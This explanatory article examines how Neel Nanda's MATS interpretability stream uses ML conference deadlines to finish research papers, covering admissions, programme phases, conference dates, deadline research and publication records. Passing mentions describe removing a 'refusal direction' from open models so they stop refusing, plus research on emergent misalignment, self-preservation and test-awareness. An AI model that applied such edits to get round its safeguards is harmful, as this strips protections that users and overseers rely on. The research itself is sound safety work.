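# Conference deadlines as a way to finish research projects in Neel Nanda's MATS stream

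## How does a project in Neel Nanda's MATS stream become a conference paper?

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a fellowship programme in which junior researchers spend about 12 weeks on an AI safety project under an experienced mentor, mostly in Berkeley or London. It began in late 2021. MATS Research, the nonprofit that runs it, pays participants a monthly stipend and covers their housing, travel and computing costs. MATS reports 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors. It recently switched from calling participants "scholars" to "fellows", though many mentors still use the old term. Each mentor or group of mentors runs a "stream" with its own research agenda.

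Neel Nanda runs one of these streams. He leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind in London and has worked with about 60 scholars, according to *Neel Nanda*, MATS's web page for the stream. His scholars' projects usually become papers for a machine learning conference (ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS). Many scholars finish the paper during a funded extension after the main programme.

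Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain what a neural network does by studying what goes on inside it. The most ambitious version is to break a network down into understandable components and work out how they interact to produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes this as the historical focus of Anthropic's team. Nanda has moved away from it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025), which he co-wrote, reported that the DeepMind team had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well. This gives scholars a wider choice of projects. One pair might study a model's internals in detail, while another only reads and edits the model's written reasoning to find out why it took a worrying action.

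### Getting into the stream

Nanda handles his own admissions. For the round that closed on 29 August 2025, he asked each applicant to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up, with up to two more hours for an executive summary. He told applicants that the ideal application would teach him something new. It would pose a hypothesis about a model, gather evidence for and against it, and lay out the analysis clearly, much like a small research paper. Nanda considers the task a fairly realistic simulation of research.

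About 32 applicants enter the exploration phase, which is online, paid and five weeks long. The first three weeks are part-time and loosely organised. Participants read papers, go to talks and work together on projects lasting a few days. The last two weeks are a full-time research sprint in pairs, which largely determines which participants continue (about 8 of the 32).

Some people who go no further than the exploration phase still write papers based on their sprint projects. Nanda helped 8 to 10 of them do so in MATS 8.0, and five found another MATS mentor through taking part. Arthur Conmy, a former scholar who now works for Nanda at DeepMind, runs his own stream, and MATS says he interviews sprint participants whom Nanda cannot take.

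Applicants to MATS's other streams fill out a general form and take central assessments. Mentors then review the candidates, often with interviews and work tests, and both sides rank each other. Nanda's sprint is a long-standing exception. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS already described a month-long remote curriculum for his scholars that ended in a sprint, which informed admission.

For the next round, Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, announced the same five weeks for about 32 people and 12 weeks for about 8. Ha also explained that the stream opens applications before the other streams to make room for the exploration phase. MATS lists the stream for Winter 2027 without restating its size, so these numbers may apply only to the two 2026 cohorts.

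### The research phase

The eight selected scholars work in pairs, full-time and in person, for 12 weeks, and each pair writes a paper. Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, a little more than the minimum, since MATS tells scholars to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor. The meetings with all four pairs take about six hours a week, and Nanda answers some questions on Slack in between.

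The scholars do the day-to-day coding and experiments themselves. Nanda says he contributes "research taste", meaning the judgement to pick a good problem, abandon a dead end in time, or notice that an experiment doesn't really test the hypothesis. He argues that such skills take "a long time" to learn, because feedback on them is poor, but very little time to use, so a short weekly meeting can make a difference. A research manager employed by MATS also meets most scholars weekly to help with planning and with whatever is blocking the work.

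MATS sets two milestones during these weeks, a research plan and a poster that scholars present at a closing symposium. Neither requires a finished paper, so a pair can meet every formal requirement of the main programme and still have most of the paper left to write.

### The extension phase

That seems to be a common position. MATS surveyed and interviewed scholars from its 2024 extension. They generally felt that by the end of the main programme, which then lasted 10 weeks, they had only just built up momentum and were far from results strong enough to publish. The evidence is thin, with 16 responses to one survey and 18 to a later one from a cohort of 36, and it comes only from people who had chosen to stay on. Still, it fits Nanda's account of his own stream, in which scholars often use the extension to finish their paper and sometimes publish a second.

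The extension has become longer since then. In 2024 it ran for four months, from 1 April to 25 July. By the time it recruited for summer 2025, MATS (2025) was offering 6 to 12 months, which is still the standard length. Nanda gives a range of 3 to 12 months for his scholars. MATS has also launched a separate Residency of 6 to 24 months for those who want more time.

Getting into the extension has also become simpler. In 2024, scholars needed their mentor's endorsement, a research plan that MATS's assessors rated highly, and their own funding, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. Of 50 applicants, 36 got in. MATS now funds the extension and decides whom to accept based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of two milestones from the main programme, the research plan and the poster (MATS, 2026). These milestones therefore matter more than they might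 appear to at the time. MATS has accepted roughly 80% of applicants in recent cohorts, and the extension usually begins about two weeks after the main programme ends.

About three-quarters of scholars continue to the extension. It is much longer than the phase before it, and MATS estimates that it makes up around 60% of scholars' time in the programme.

Mentors usually meet scholars less often during the extension, and MATS expects scholars to run their projects with a high degree of autonomy. Alumni of the 2024 extension advised their successors to plan for a mentor's absence. Research managers filled part of the gap. Scholars found them more helpful than during the main programme, which MATS attributed largely to reduced mentor contact and greater independence. It is hard to tell how far this applies to Nanda's scholars, because his figure of an hour and a half a week is for the research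 phase and MATS did not break its survey down by stream.

### How the three conferences work

Large machine learning conferences do much of what journals do in other sciences. Researchers submit papers, other researchers review them, and the conference publishes the ones it accepts. The top venues Nanda refers to are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Each has one submission deadline a year for its main programme.

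In 2026, the paper deadlines were 28 January for ICML, 6 May for NeurIPS (*Call For Papers 2026*) and 25 September for ICLR. Conferences are named for the year they meet, so the September 2026 deadline is for ICLR 2027. The deadline for ICLR 2026 was in September 2025 (ICLR, *Call for Papers*). The next deadline is 22 January 2027, for ICML 2027. Huang, Mairal and colleagues announced it along with the conference's call for papers in *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*. ICML plans to send out its decisions in early May.

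| Conference | Abstract due | Paper due | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 19 September 2025 | 24 September 2025 | 25 January 2026 |
| ICML 2026 | 23 January 2026 | 28 January 2026 | not listed in the call |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 4 May 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 24 September 2026 |
| ICLR 2027 | 18 September 2026 | 25 September 2026 | 16 December 2026 |
| ICML 2027 | 14 January 2027 | 22 January 2027 | 3 May 2027 |

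A few days before the paper is due, the team registers a title, an abstract and a list of authors. ICLR and ICML both remove placeholder abstracts, and ICLR does not allow authors to be added after the abstract deadline. The main text of the paper can run to 9 pages at ICLR and 8 at ICML, with unlimited space for references and appendices. ICLR reviewers don't have to read appendices, so a pair needs to fit whatever it most wants them to see into the main text. ICML never grants extensions, and ICLR allows no corrections, however small, between the deadline and the release of the reviews.

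Review is double-blind, so reviewers and authors don't know each other's identities, though authors can still post the paper publicly online during review. At ICLR, the reviews for the current round came out on 5 November, and authors had until 18 November to reply and upload a revision. Reviewers and the area chairs who oversee them then confer until the decision on 16 December, about 12 weeks after submission, compared with 20 weeks at NeurIPS in 2026.

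ICLR also lets each person submit at most one paper where no author has previously published at a recognised conference or journal. ICLR links much of the recent surge in submissions across the field to papers with no author qualified to review. The cap shouldn't affect a scholar with no publications who has Nanda or another published researcher as a co-author.

Scholars can submit a rejected paper to another conference, with or without revising it, but ICLR and ICML forbid submitting a paper to two venues at once. Workshops that publish no proceedings are an exception. Scholars can present early results at these smaller meetings, which are attached to the main conferences, and submit the full paper elsewhere.

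The three conferences are spread over the year, so a team that misses one deadline waits three to five months for the next. Resubmitting after a rejection can be more awkward, because decisions can come after the next conference's abstract deadline. NeurIPS planned to announce its 2026 decisions on 24 September, six days after ICLR's abstract deadline and one day before ICLR's paper deadline. A team that wanted to resubmit to ICLR straight away had to register an abstract before it knew its NeurIPS result. The previous winter, ICLR scheduled its decisions for two days after ICML's abstract deadline. This winter, teams have more time, with five weeks between ICLR's decisions and ICML's paper deadline.

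### Where the deadlines fall for Nanda's scholars

The cohort dates line up fairly well with the conference calendar, though neither Nanda nor MATS says that they were chosen to follow it. The research phase that began in January 2026 ended on 27 March, almost six weeks before the NeurIPS deadline. The summer phase ended on 21 August, five weeks before the ICLR deadline. Both gaps are slightly longer than the month Nanda advises setting aside for the write-up. The extension begins about two weeks after the research phase ends, so both deadlines fell within its first month.

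The longer extension also gives a project more chances to submit, either to try again with the same paper or to submit a second one. The four-month extension in 2024 included only one top-venue deadline, for NeurIPS on 22 May, and one for an ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability a week later. A six-month extension from either of the 2026 cohorts covers two top-venue deadlines, and a full year normally covers all three.

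The whole process is still slow. Someone who applied to Nanda in August 2025, reached the research phase and submitted to NeurIPS the following May would get a decision on 24 September 2026, nearly 13 months after applying. If NeurIPS rejected the paper and the team then submitted it to ICML, the next decision would come in May 2027.

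## Why tie the end of a project to a conference deadline?

Nanda observes in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* that "projects rarely feel done" and that even a team with enough results to publish still has open questions. He also finds that people enjoy running experiments more than writing, so they leave the paper to the last minute. He typically recommends switching to the write-up a month before a conference deadline, if possible.

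### Why it is hard to know when to stop

In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda divides a project into four stages. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem, which can be quick if a mentor suggests one. In exploration, they gather information, usually by running many fast, rough experiments, until they know what questions to ask. In understanding, they test specific hypotheses and try to become convinced of an answer. In distillation, they reduce the findings to a few claims, build a case that would persuade a sceptical outsider, and write it up.

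In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda gave the example of a team that wants to know why a model acts to preserve itself. After exploring, the team might suspect that the model is simply confused. To test this, it could change the part of the prompt that seems to cause the confusion and see what happens. The team would then have to convince people who had never worked on the problem.

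In interpretability, exploration often takes up more than half of a project. In a 12-week research phase, that would leave a pair less than six weeks to test its hypotheses and write the paper. Nanda says junior researchers often don't realise that exploration is a stage, and feel they are failing because they have no clear hypothesis yet.

The understanding stage is the hardest to end. It finishes when the researcher is "fairly convinced" that a hypothesis is true or false, and no particular experiment marks that point. Nanda also wants researchers to keep doubting their results by looking for other explanations, checking for bugs, and comparing their method with strong baselines (the simpler or standard methods that people might use instead). Any of these checks can raise a new question, so a careful scholar could keep working for months without doing anything wrong.

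Nanda offers a rough test for when to start writing. Researchers list what they have found, ideally show the list to someone else, and consider how comfortable they would be defending each result, why anyone would care, and which parts were hard to do. But he calls the decision a "hard and subtle question" and largely a matter of research taste, which beginners have had little chance to develop.

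A scholar can rely on Nanda's judgement instead, and he encourages beginners to use a mentor this way. But his time is limited. He told 80,000 Hours that he takes on eight scholars roughly every six months but is "not very good" at getting them to move on, so he was supervising about 16 at the time.

A deadline gives a scholar a reason to stop that doesn't depend on research taste. This is an inference from Nanda's advice. He says that stopping is difficult and recommends working back from a deadline, but he doesn't present the deadline as the solution.

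### What the last month is for

Nanda's own reasons for the month are about writing. The first is that people often notice gaps in their argument and missing experiments only when they try to write it down, and many say they didn't really understand their project until then. A team that notices a missing experiment three weeks before the deadline may still have time to run it. The second reason is that research has little effect if nobody reads or understands it, and clear writing takes many rounds of revision.

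In one post Nanda recommends that scholars "make a start on distillation" a month before the deadline, and in the other that they switch to it then. He expects experiments to continue during distillation, which includes sanity checks and stronger baselines. Sometimes the team also returns to an earlier stage because the findings turn out to be messier than they thought.

Nanda sets out an order for the work, though he doesn't say how many days each step should take:

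1. **Check the evidence.** Before writing, the team verifies its critical experiments, if possible by implementing them again in a different way. Nanda would like teams to verify every experiment worth mentioning, or at least 75% of them.
2. **Compress the findings.** The team reduces the project to between one and three claims, each with a brief reason why it matters and ideally one to three key experiments. Explaining the project aloud or planning a talk can help.
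3. **Attack the claims.** The team looks for flaws in the experiments and for ways the evidence could be sound but the claim false.
4. **Outline the paper.** The team writes the introduction in bullet points, then the whole paper, and cuts anything that has no clear role.
5. **Make the figures.** Rough versions of the main graphs help the team see whether the results support the claims and what is missing.
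6. **Write a draft and revise it.** The team turns the outline into prose with full technical detail, then edits it repeatedly.

Compressing research into a paper can mean leaving out most of what a team knows. Nanda described his paper on grokking as "more like two papers". Grokking is when a small model suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. In one part, he and his co-authors worked out the algorithm that the model used for modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock). In the other, they showed that it formed gradually, well before the sudden improvement. They had to fit both parts into one page limit, and could do so because the two claims belonged to the same story.

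He also gives an example of why a team should try to disprove its claims even when the evidence looks good. In a project on whether different networks learn the same solution, he predicted which algorithm a small model would use, before he had the key results. The results seemed to confirm his prediction, and he felt very confident. Later work found that the model used a different algorithm based on the same area of mathematics.

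Nanda recommends getting feedback after every step, and says he can comment much faster on an outline than on eight pages of dense prose. At one meeting a week, a pair would see him about four times in the month, and most of those meetings would pass before they had a full draft to show him. Meetings may also be less frequent if the month falls in the extension. He suggests teams swap drafts with other people writing papers, even close to the deadline.

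### Leaving the conference until the end

Nanda tries to keep the conference from shaping the earlier part of the project. He recommends that his mentees spend most of their time doing the best science they can. Near the end, he and the mentees work out how to present it in the most "conference-friendly" way, then write and submit the paper. They can undo any changes that made the paper noticeably worse when they later post it on arXiv, a public website where researchers share papers without waiting for peer review.

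Ending a project at a conference deadline is a compromise between what Nanda values and what scholars may need. He thinks doing work people respect matters more than conference acceptance, at least in AI safety, and says he is fortunate to be able to work that way. But he accepts that a first-author paper at a top conference can meaningfully boost someone's career, especially if it is one of their first two. He told 80,000 Hours that a paper is a "portable credential", because good work counts wherever the author did it.

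The order matters because only some changes are easy to reverse. A team that moved an important limitation to an appendix to save space can move it back, but it can do little about having chosen the wrong question six months earlier. Choosing the wrong question is one of the risks Nanda sees in aiming for acceptance from the start.

### How much time the rule leaves

The timetable could be tight. The 2024 extension opened on 1 April, and the NeurIPS deadline was 22 May. A team following Nanda's rule would have started writing around 22 April, leaving three weeks for experiments and a month for the paper. A team aiming for the ICML workshop instead had one more week.

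Three weeks might be enough to finish a project that was already going well, but it is very little time for a team that had only just started making good progress. Teams in the 2024 extension also had no second top-venue deadline to fall back on.

The 2026 dates were even tighter for anyone aiming at the first deadline. A winter pair submitting to NeurIPS would have needed to start writing by 6 April, a few days before the extension was due to begin. For the summer cohort, the date to start writing for ICLR was only four days after the end of the research phase. In both cases, a pair following the rule would have needed most of its results by the end of the 12 weeks.

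The longer extension makes it much easier to wait for the next deadline. A winter scholar who skipped NeurIPS and aimed for ICLR in September had about four and a half months of the extension before needing to start writing. A summer scholar aiming for ICML in January has about three and a half months. These figures come from applying Nanda's rule to the published dates, as neither he nor MATS sets out such a timetable.

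### What MATS concluded from the 2024 extension

MATS made a similar point out of concern for project management, noting in its review of the 2024 extension that conference deadlines tended to be important milestones for scholars and shaped what they focused on. Scholars liked having fewer events and more freedom than in the main programme, but some had trouble with motivation or productivity, and some felt isolated. Scholars were evenly split between producing less than they had originally planned, meeting their goals and exceeding them.

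Some scholars suggested adding "soft deadlines or milestones" and matching the scope of projects to conference dates. MATS staff thought this would help many scholars, because scholars tended to focus on hands-on work and neglect planning. They proposed that research managers help scholars plan around relevant deadlines, and considered adding soft milestones tied to those dates for the whole extension. They wanted to keep the structure light so that scholars would keep their independence.

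The review records what scholars and staff thought would help. MATS didn't compare scholars who worked to a conference deadline with scholars who didn't, so the review can't show that the deadlines led to more or better papers.

### Do deadlines help people finish?

For more than 20 years, the best-known evidence that deadlines help came from a 2002 paper by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. The journal *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026).

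The paper had two main experiments. In one, 99 professionals on an executive course at MIT had to write three short papers. Some were given evenly spaced deadlines and others chose their own, and Ariely and Wertenbroch reported better grades for those who were given deadlines. In the other, 60 people proofread three documents, each containing 100 errors, over three weeks. One group had a document due every seven days, another chose their own deadlines, and the third had everything due on the last day. The group with weekly deadlines reportedly made an average of 136.1 corrections, and the group with a single deadline made 71.1.

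Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) say in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* that the difference was implausibly large. They also found that 18 of the 20 people in the single-deadline group had a "twin" who made exactly the same number of corrections on each of the three documents. They concluded that someone had severely tampered with the proofreading data or made it up, and found evidence of tampering in the classroom data too. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, asked the journal to retract the paper. Ariely said that the data "cannot be trusted" and that he wasn't sure how this had happened.

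The proofreading result had also failed to replicate. Hyndman and Bisin (2024), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the experiment with 120 people, 40 in each group, and doubled the payment for each error found. The type of deadline made no significant difference to the number of errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. Only 54 of the 120 submitted all three documents. The group with evenly spaced deadlines submitted slightly fewer than the others.

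In *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2019), the same two economists had already found that students did worse when they had deadlines. The students either completed each task or failed it, with no credit for partial work and no late submissions. Bisin and Hyndman attributed the result to students waiting until shortly before the deadline and then finding the task harder than they had expected.

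A conference deadline is similarly strict, but a team that runs short of time can drop an experiment or make a narrower claim and still submit a paper. Hyndman and Bisin note that this ability to trade quality for time could change how deadlines affect performance. Students correcting meaningless text for 20 cents an error also have very different reasons to finish from those of full-time researchers who work in pairs and meet a mentor. These experiments are therefore weak evidence for or against using deadlines in MATS.

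The MATS survey should be read with caution, because people can want deadlines without benefiting from them. In the replication, 37 of the 40 people who could set their own deadlines did so for the first two documents, yet they did no better than anyone else. Wertenbroch, responding to criticism of the 2002 paper, also says that the demand for deadlines replicated but their effectiveness didn't. Scholars' requests to MATS for soft deadlines are evidence only of demand. Soft milestones may not help much either. Hyndman and Bisin cite a 2011 study by Burger and colleagues in which people with intermediate targets performed significantly worse than people without them.

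Nanda's case for starting to write early is stronger, because it doesn't depend on deadlines making people work harder. The students in the 2019 experiment started late and misjudged the difficulty, and setting aside a month for writing gives a team some protection against both mistakes. But the conference enforces only the submission date, so the scholars, their mentor and their research manager decide whether a pair stops research and starts writing a month before it.

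## What have the stream's projects produced?

When Nanda opened applications on 30 July 2025, he said that in three years he had mentored 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 MATS papers and 15 top conference papers. MATS has since put the number of scholars at about 60 without giving a number of papers, and elsewhere on the same page it puts his alumni at about 50.

ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel*, an online list of his publications, gives a rough idea of what has come out since. It has 46 entries up to ICLR 2026, of which 24 are papers at top venues, 18 are workshop papers and 4 are journal papers. Two of the top-venue papers are from 2023, seven from 2024, ten from 2025 and five from ICLR 2026. Seven of the 24 are from conferences held after Nanda gave his totals. But the list covers everything he has co-authored, including the grokking paper, which he led himself, and it doesn't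 show which papers came from MATS, so the number of top-venue papers by his scholars is probably lower than 24.

### How many scholars publish?

Nanda gave three different accounts of how often his scholars publish in the same announcement. He wrote that "all recent scholars" had published their research-phase paper at a top venue as co-first authors, meaning they shared the most prominent place in the author list. He also wrote that "the typical scholar" publishes at least one such paper. In a footnote, he wrote that "almost all" scholars in recent cohorts had published a conference paper as co-first authors, and that many of the 30 papers were too recent to have finished peer review.

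The safest wording is probably "almost all", and it can only apply to recent cohorts. If each of the 15 top conference papers had two first authors, they would account for at most 30 of the 50 people Nanda had mentored. He told applicants that his priority is to help them do great research and that publishing is "a bonus".

These figures leave out papers by the 8 to 10 people who wrote up their sprint projects without entering the research phase. There may have been only four or five such papers if both members of each sprint pair stayed involved. Nanda doesn't say where these papers appeared.

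### Which papers came from the stream?

Nanda picked out several papers as examples of what scholars had done during the programme. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found that chat models' refusal of harmful requests depends on one direction in the space of the model's internal activity. Anyone who can edit an open model can remove that direction with little compute, and the model then stops refusing. Nanda says the paper inspired projects at several leading AI companies, including work at Meta on a fix. Another paper introduced transcoders, which approximate part of a model with a larger component that is easier to interpret. He says it came out nine months before Anthropic's better-known papers on transcoders.

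Both papers appeared at an ICML workshop in 2024 and then at NeurIPS 2024. These venues match the two deadlines in the 2024 extension, which were for NeurIPS and ICML's mechanistic interpretability workshop. The match is only suggestive, because ML Anthology doesn't include the workshop's name or the submission dates. If it was the same workshop, its deadline came a week after the NeurIPS deadline, so it gave the teams a second place to present the same work rather than a trial run for the conference. They could also present there sooner, since ICML meets in the summer and NeurIPS in December.

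Of Nanda's 24 papers at top venues, seven also have a workshop version with the same or almost the same title. At least two more seem to have developed from workshop papers with different titles.

Nanda also mentioned work on fundamental problems with sparse autoencoders, and a follow-up that "(mostly) fixed them". A sparse autoencoder breaks down a model's internal activity into many components, in the hope that people can interpret each one. His description fits two papers on the list. The first, at ICLR 2025, argues that these components aren't the model's true basic units. The second, at ICML 2025, proposes a new design, the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder. Bart Bussmann was an author of both papers, which appeared at consecutive top conferences.

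The table shows how strong the link to Nanda's stream is for some of the papers.

| Subject | Earlier appearance | Top venue | Link to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | ICML 2024 workshop | NeurIPS 2024 | Nanda describes it as scholars' work |
| Transcoders | ICML 2024 workshop | NeurIPS 2024 | Nanda describes it as scholars' work |
| How models recognise people and things they know about | None listed | ICLR 2025 | Nanda describes it as scholars' work |
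| Matryoshka sparse autoencoders | None listed | ICML 2025 | Fits Nanda's description of a follow-up |
| How models learn a task from examples in the prompt | ICLR 2025 workshop | ICML 2025 | Authors thank MATS but name no stream |
| Emergent misalignment | Forum post, July 2025 | ICLR 2026 | Fits Nanda's description of work in MATS 8.0 |
| Thought Anchors | Paper online, June 2025 | None listed | Authors thank members of the stream |
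| Thought Branches | None listed | ICLR 2026 | Same two lead authors as Thought Anchors |

Nanda said that by the middle of MATS 8.0, some of his scholars had helped explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. He said MIT Technology Review had interviewed them about it.

### One project in detail: Thought Anchors

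Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) examines which sentences in that chain determine the answer.

An obvious way to measure how much each sentence in a model's reasoning matters is to interrupt the model after each one, make it answer immediately, and see when the answer changes. This test underrates plans made early in the reasoning. When the team tried it, calculations seemed to matter most, but a calculation may only carry out a plan that the model settled on much earlier.

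The team therefore let the model finish its reasoning. For each sentence, they ran 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 in which the model wrote something else at that point. They left out cases where the replacement meant much the same as the original, then compared the two sets' final answers using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. By this measure, the most important sentences were those in which the model made a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked. Calculations and recalled facts mattered less.

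In one example, the model's task was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero. In its thirteenth sentence, the model suggested converting the number to decimal instead, which eventually led it to find the mistake. When the team had the model replace that sentence with something different, its answer was usually wrong.

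The main experiments used 20 responses from one model, a correct and an incorrect one for each of ten maths problems. The team chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They also tested the links between sentences by stopping the model from attending to a sentence and measuring how its later predictions changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 responses, but the average correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences close together. The team considered this substantial because the two methods measure partly different things, but it is still a fairly weak correlation.

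The work has a good, though not exclusive, link to the stream. Bogdan and Macar wrote in a forum post that they did it as part of MATS, and they thanked members of Nanda's stream for brainstorming and discussions. Arthur Conmy and Nanda share senior authorship, and Conmy led the research, according to MATS's page *Arthur Conmy*.

The paper went online in June 2025, after the usual time for the NeurIPS deadline and about three months before the ICLR deadline on 24 September. Bogdan and Macar called it preliminary work. ML Anthology doesn't list it at any conference or workshop. The abstract on MATS's listing seems to come from a later version. Unlike the June abstract, it says that the links between sentences can help predict how hard a problem is and how sequential or diffuse reasoning is in different subjects.

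The same two scholars then led a second paper that did reach a top venue. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpreting a model's reasoning requires resampling, because the text up to any given sentence could have continued in many ways and a single transcript shows only one. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, so the team must have submitted it by 24 September 2025, about three months after posting the first.

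### When did the results appear?

Other papers that Nanda co-authored for ICLR 2026 became public at different times. Nanda's page on the forum LessWrong has a post on the emergent misalignment paper from 14 July 2025, ten weeks before the deadline. A post on the traces that narrow training leaves inside a model followed on 5 September, 19 days before the deadline. A post on making models that suspect they are being tested behave as they would in real use went up on 30 October, five weeks after the deadline.

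At least some of the findings in the first two papers therefore existed before the final weeks. The ICLR deadline may have prompted the teams to run more experiments or turn their findings into full conference papers, but it doesn't explain why they had findings to report in July. A forum post can be much less complete than the paper that follows it, so these dates don't show how much work remained.

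### What did the 2024 extension produce?

The only survey of output is one MATS ran across all streams for its 2024 extension. About 75% of scholars had published their research in some form. MATS counted blog posts and code as well as papers, which is a much lower bar than Nanda uses for his stream.

MATS gives two versions of its conference publication figure. It reports in the summary of its review that 57% of those who had published had work accepted at a conference, but later in the review that 57% of the total cohort had published a peer-reviewed paper.

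The first version fits the numbers better. If 14 of the 18 scholars who answered the later survey had published something, that would be 78%, or roughly three-quarters. If 8 of those 14 had a conference paper, that would be 57%. No whole number of people out of 18 rounds to 57%, since ten would be 56% and eleven would be 61%, and no whole number out of the full cohort of 36 does either. The counts of 14 and 8 are a reconstruction, since MATS didn't publish the counts. MATS also wrote "around 57%" in the later passage, which could loosely mean ten out of 18.

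On the first reading, only 8 of the 18 respondents (44%) had a conference paper. MATS also doesn't say which conferences it counted or whether it included workshops.

The figure might be too high, because half the cohort didn't take part in the follow-up and people with a publication may have been more willing to reply. It might also be too low, because MATS's data stop in early December 2024, before ICLR announced decisions for its 2025 conference. A scholar who missed NeurIPS in May and submitted to ICLR in the autumn would still have been waiting for a result.

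The even split between scholars who fell short of their goals, met them and exceeded them is also hard to interpret, because the goals could differ in ambition. Someone who finished one of two planned papers would rank below someone who planned only a blog post and wrote it.

Many scholars told MATS that the extension is often the only part of the programme in which they produce work that others can read and judge. This supports giving scholars more time, but it doesn't show what the deadlines during the extension contributed.

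### Could deadlines explain the publication record?

Every paper at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS met a deadline, because those conferences require it. A count of papers at top conferences would therefore seem to show that deadlines work, even if they made no difference to whether people finished. The count would also exclude good work that a team finished in its own time and sent to a journal. Three of the journal papers on Nanda's list are in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which takes submissions year-round.

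Nanda also chooses people who are likely to do well. The sprint that narrows 32 participants to 8 has a fixed end, so it probably favours people who can already produce results by a set date. Previous experience explains less than one might expect, since five of his eight scholars in MATS 8.0 had done little interpretability research before. As of the 2025 announcement, his four most recent cohorts had 33 people, including seven undergraduates and five former software engineers. But they also included nine machine learning PhD students or recent graduates and a machine learning postdoc, who might well have published anyway.

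MATS scholars in general were promising. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors judged that 77% of the 56 scholars they evaluated could achieve a first-author paper at a top conference. The people in the extension survey had also passed a second selection, for the extension, before anyone measured their output.

Scholars also get a great deal of help. Nanda's advice on which problem to pursue could affect the outcome more than when they start writing. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025), the ICML paper on learning from examples, had other support too. Its authors thank one organisation for computing resources and two people for "guidance and management throughout the project". One of the two, Matthew Wearden, was on the MATS team.

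Each cohort has only four main papers, so a single rejection lowers the success rate by 25 percentage points, and acceptance depends partly on luck.

Neither Nanda nor MATS has published results for a similar group with the same mentor, money and time but no conference deadline. The people who left after the sprint and still wrote papers are the closest comparison group. But they missed the 12 weeks of full-time research, and they could submit to the same conferences as everyone else. Comparing them with the scholars who stayed would measure the value of the research phase more than the effect of deadlines.

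## Does working to a deadline trade depth for polish?

Working to a deadline probably does trade some depth for polish, though most of the evidence is about machine learning in general, not Nanda's scholars. Critics say that conference deadlines lead researchers to cut experiments short, pick questions that fit the calendar, and write what reviewers like instead of what is true. Nanda largely agrees about reviewers, and his advice is meant to limit the damage, though it does less to address the choice of question.

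### Stopping experiments too early

Yoshua Bengio wrote *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning* while he was a member of the NeurIPS advisory board and the ICLR board. He argued that researchers rushing to meet a deadline don't have time to check their work properly, and that they submit papers they would once have held back. Some of these papers contain errors or lack rigour, and authors often don't fix them after acceptance because they have moved on to the next paper.

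Katherine Lee wrote in *Submit to journals* (2018) that a team whose project is unfinished in the last week before a deadline can rush it or wait for the next conference. If it rushes, it may skip a critical experiment and write the paper in the final hours. Computing power is also scarcest then because everyone wants it at once, and Lee saw machines sit underused for weeks after major deadlines. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes research groups that pool their computing power and prioritize work partly by conference deadlines.

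Bengio and Lee were writing from experience. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) provides data on when authors submitted 28,086 papers to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. ICLR accepted about 44% of papers submitted at least a week early and about 43% of last-minute ones. The correlation between submitting early and being accepted was only 0.05. Both rates are higher than the overall acceptance rate of 38.9%, and it's unclear how the figures fit together.

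Upload time is also a poor guide to rushing, since a careful team may keep checking its results until the last hour before submitting. So the study gives little support to the idea that last-minute papers are much worse, but it doesn't test Bengio's claim either, because reviewers can easily miss an experiment that the authors never ran.

This year, ICLR authors had nearly eight weeks between the paper deadline and the last day for uploading a revision. A pair could use that time to run experiments it had left out of the submission.

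### Choosing questions that fit the calendar

Bengio wrote that students sometimes came to him two months before a deadline to ask for an idea they could finish in time. Lee thought a three-month cycle mostly produces incremental work, apart from projects that build on something larger. Lee's list of neglected questions included developing better metrics, doing theory, and working out what it means for a model to be interpretable.

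Lee argued that letting a three-month project run over is different from starting a six-month project, because people choose different questions when they expect to have six months. A scholar with a long extension can skip a deadline and keep going, but the extra time doesn't change what the pair chose to study at the start.

Pressure to choose projects that progress quickly is a problem for Nanda's stream, but conferences are only part of the cause. The research phase lasts 12 weeks regardless of conference dates, and a pair has to show MATS a research plan and a poster during it. Even without an ICLR deadline, scholars would have good reason to pick something they could make progress on by the end of the programme.

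Nanda's advice also leads beginners towards safer questions. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, he suggests choosing projects whose story will be "pretty obvious", such as showing that a new method beats the best existing one on some measure. This makes sense for beginners, who find it hard to tell when they have enough to write up. But a scholar who follows it is unlikely to spend the year on a question like what "interpretable" means.

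A question too big for one deadline can sometimes be split into several papers, as the stream's work on sparse autoencoders was. Nobody has published a list of the projects they turned down, so it is unknown how often scholars drop a better question because they couldn't finish it by the deadline.

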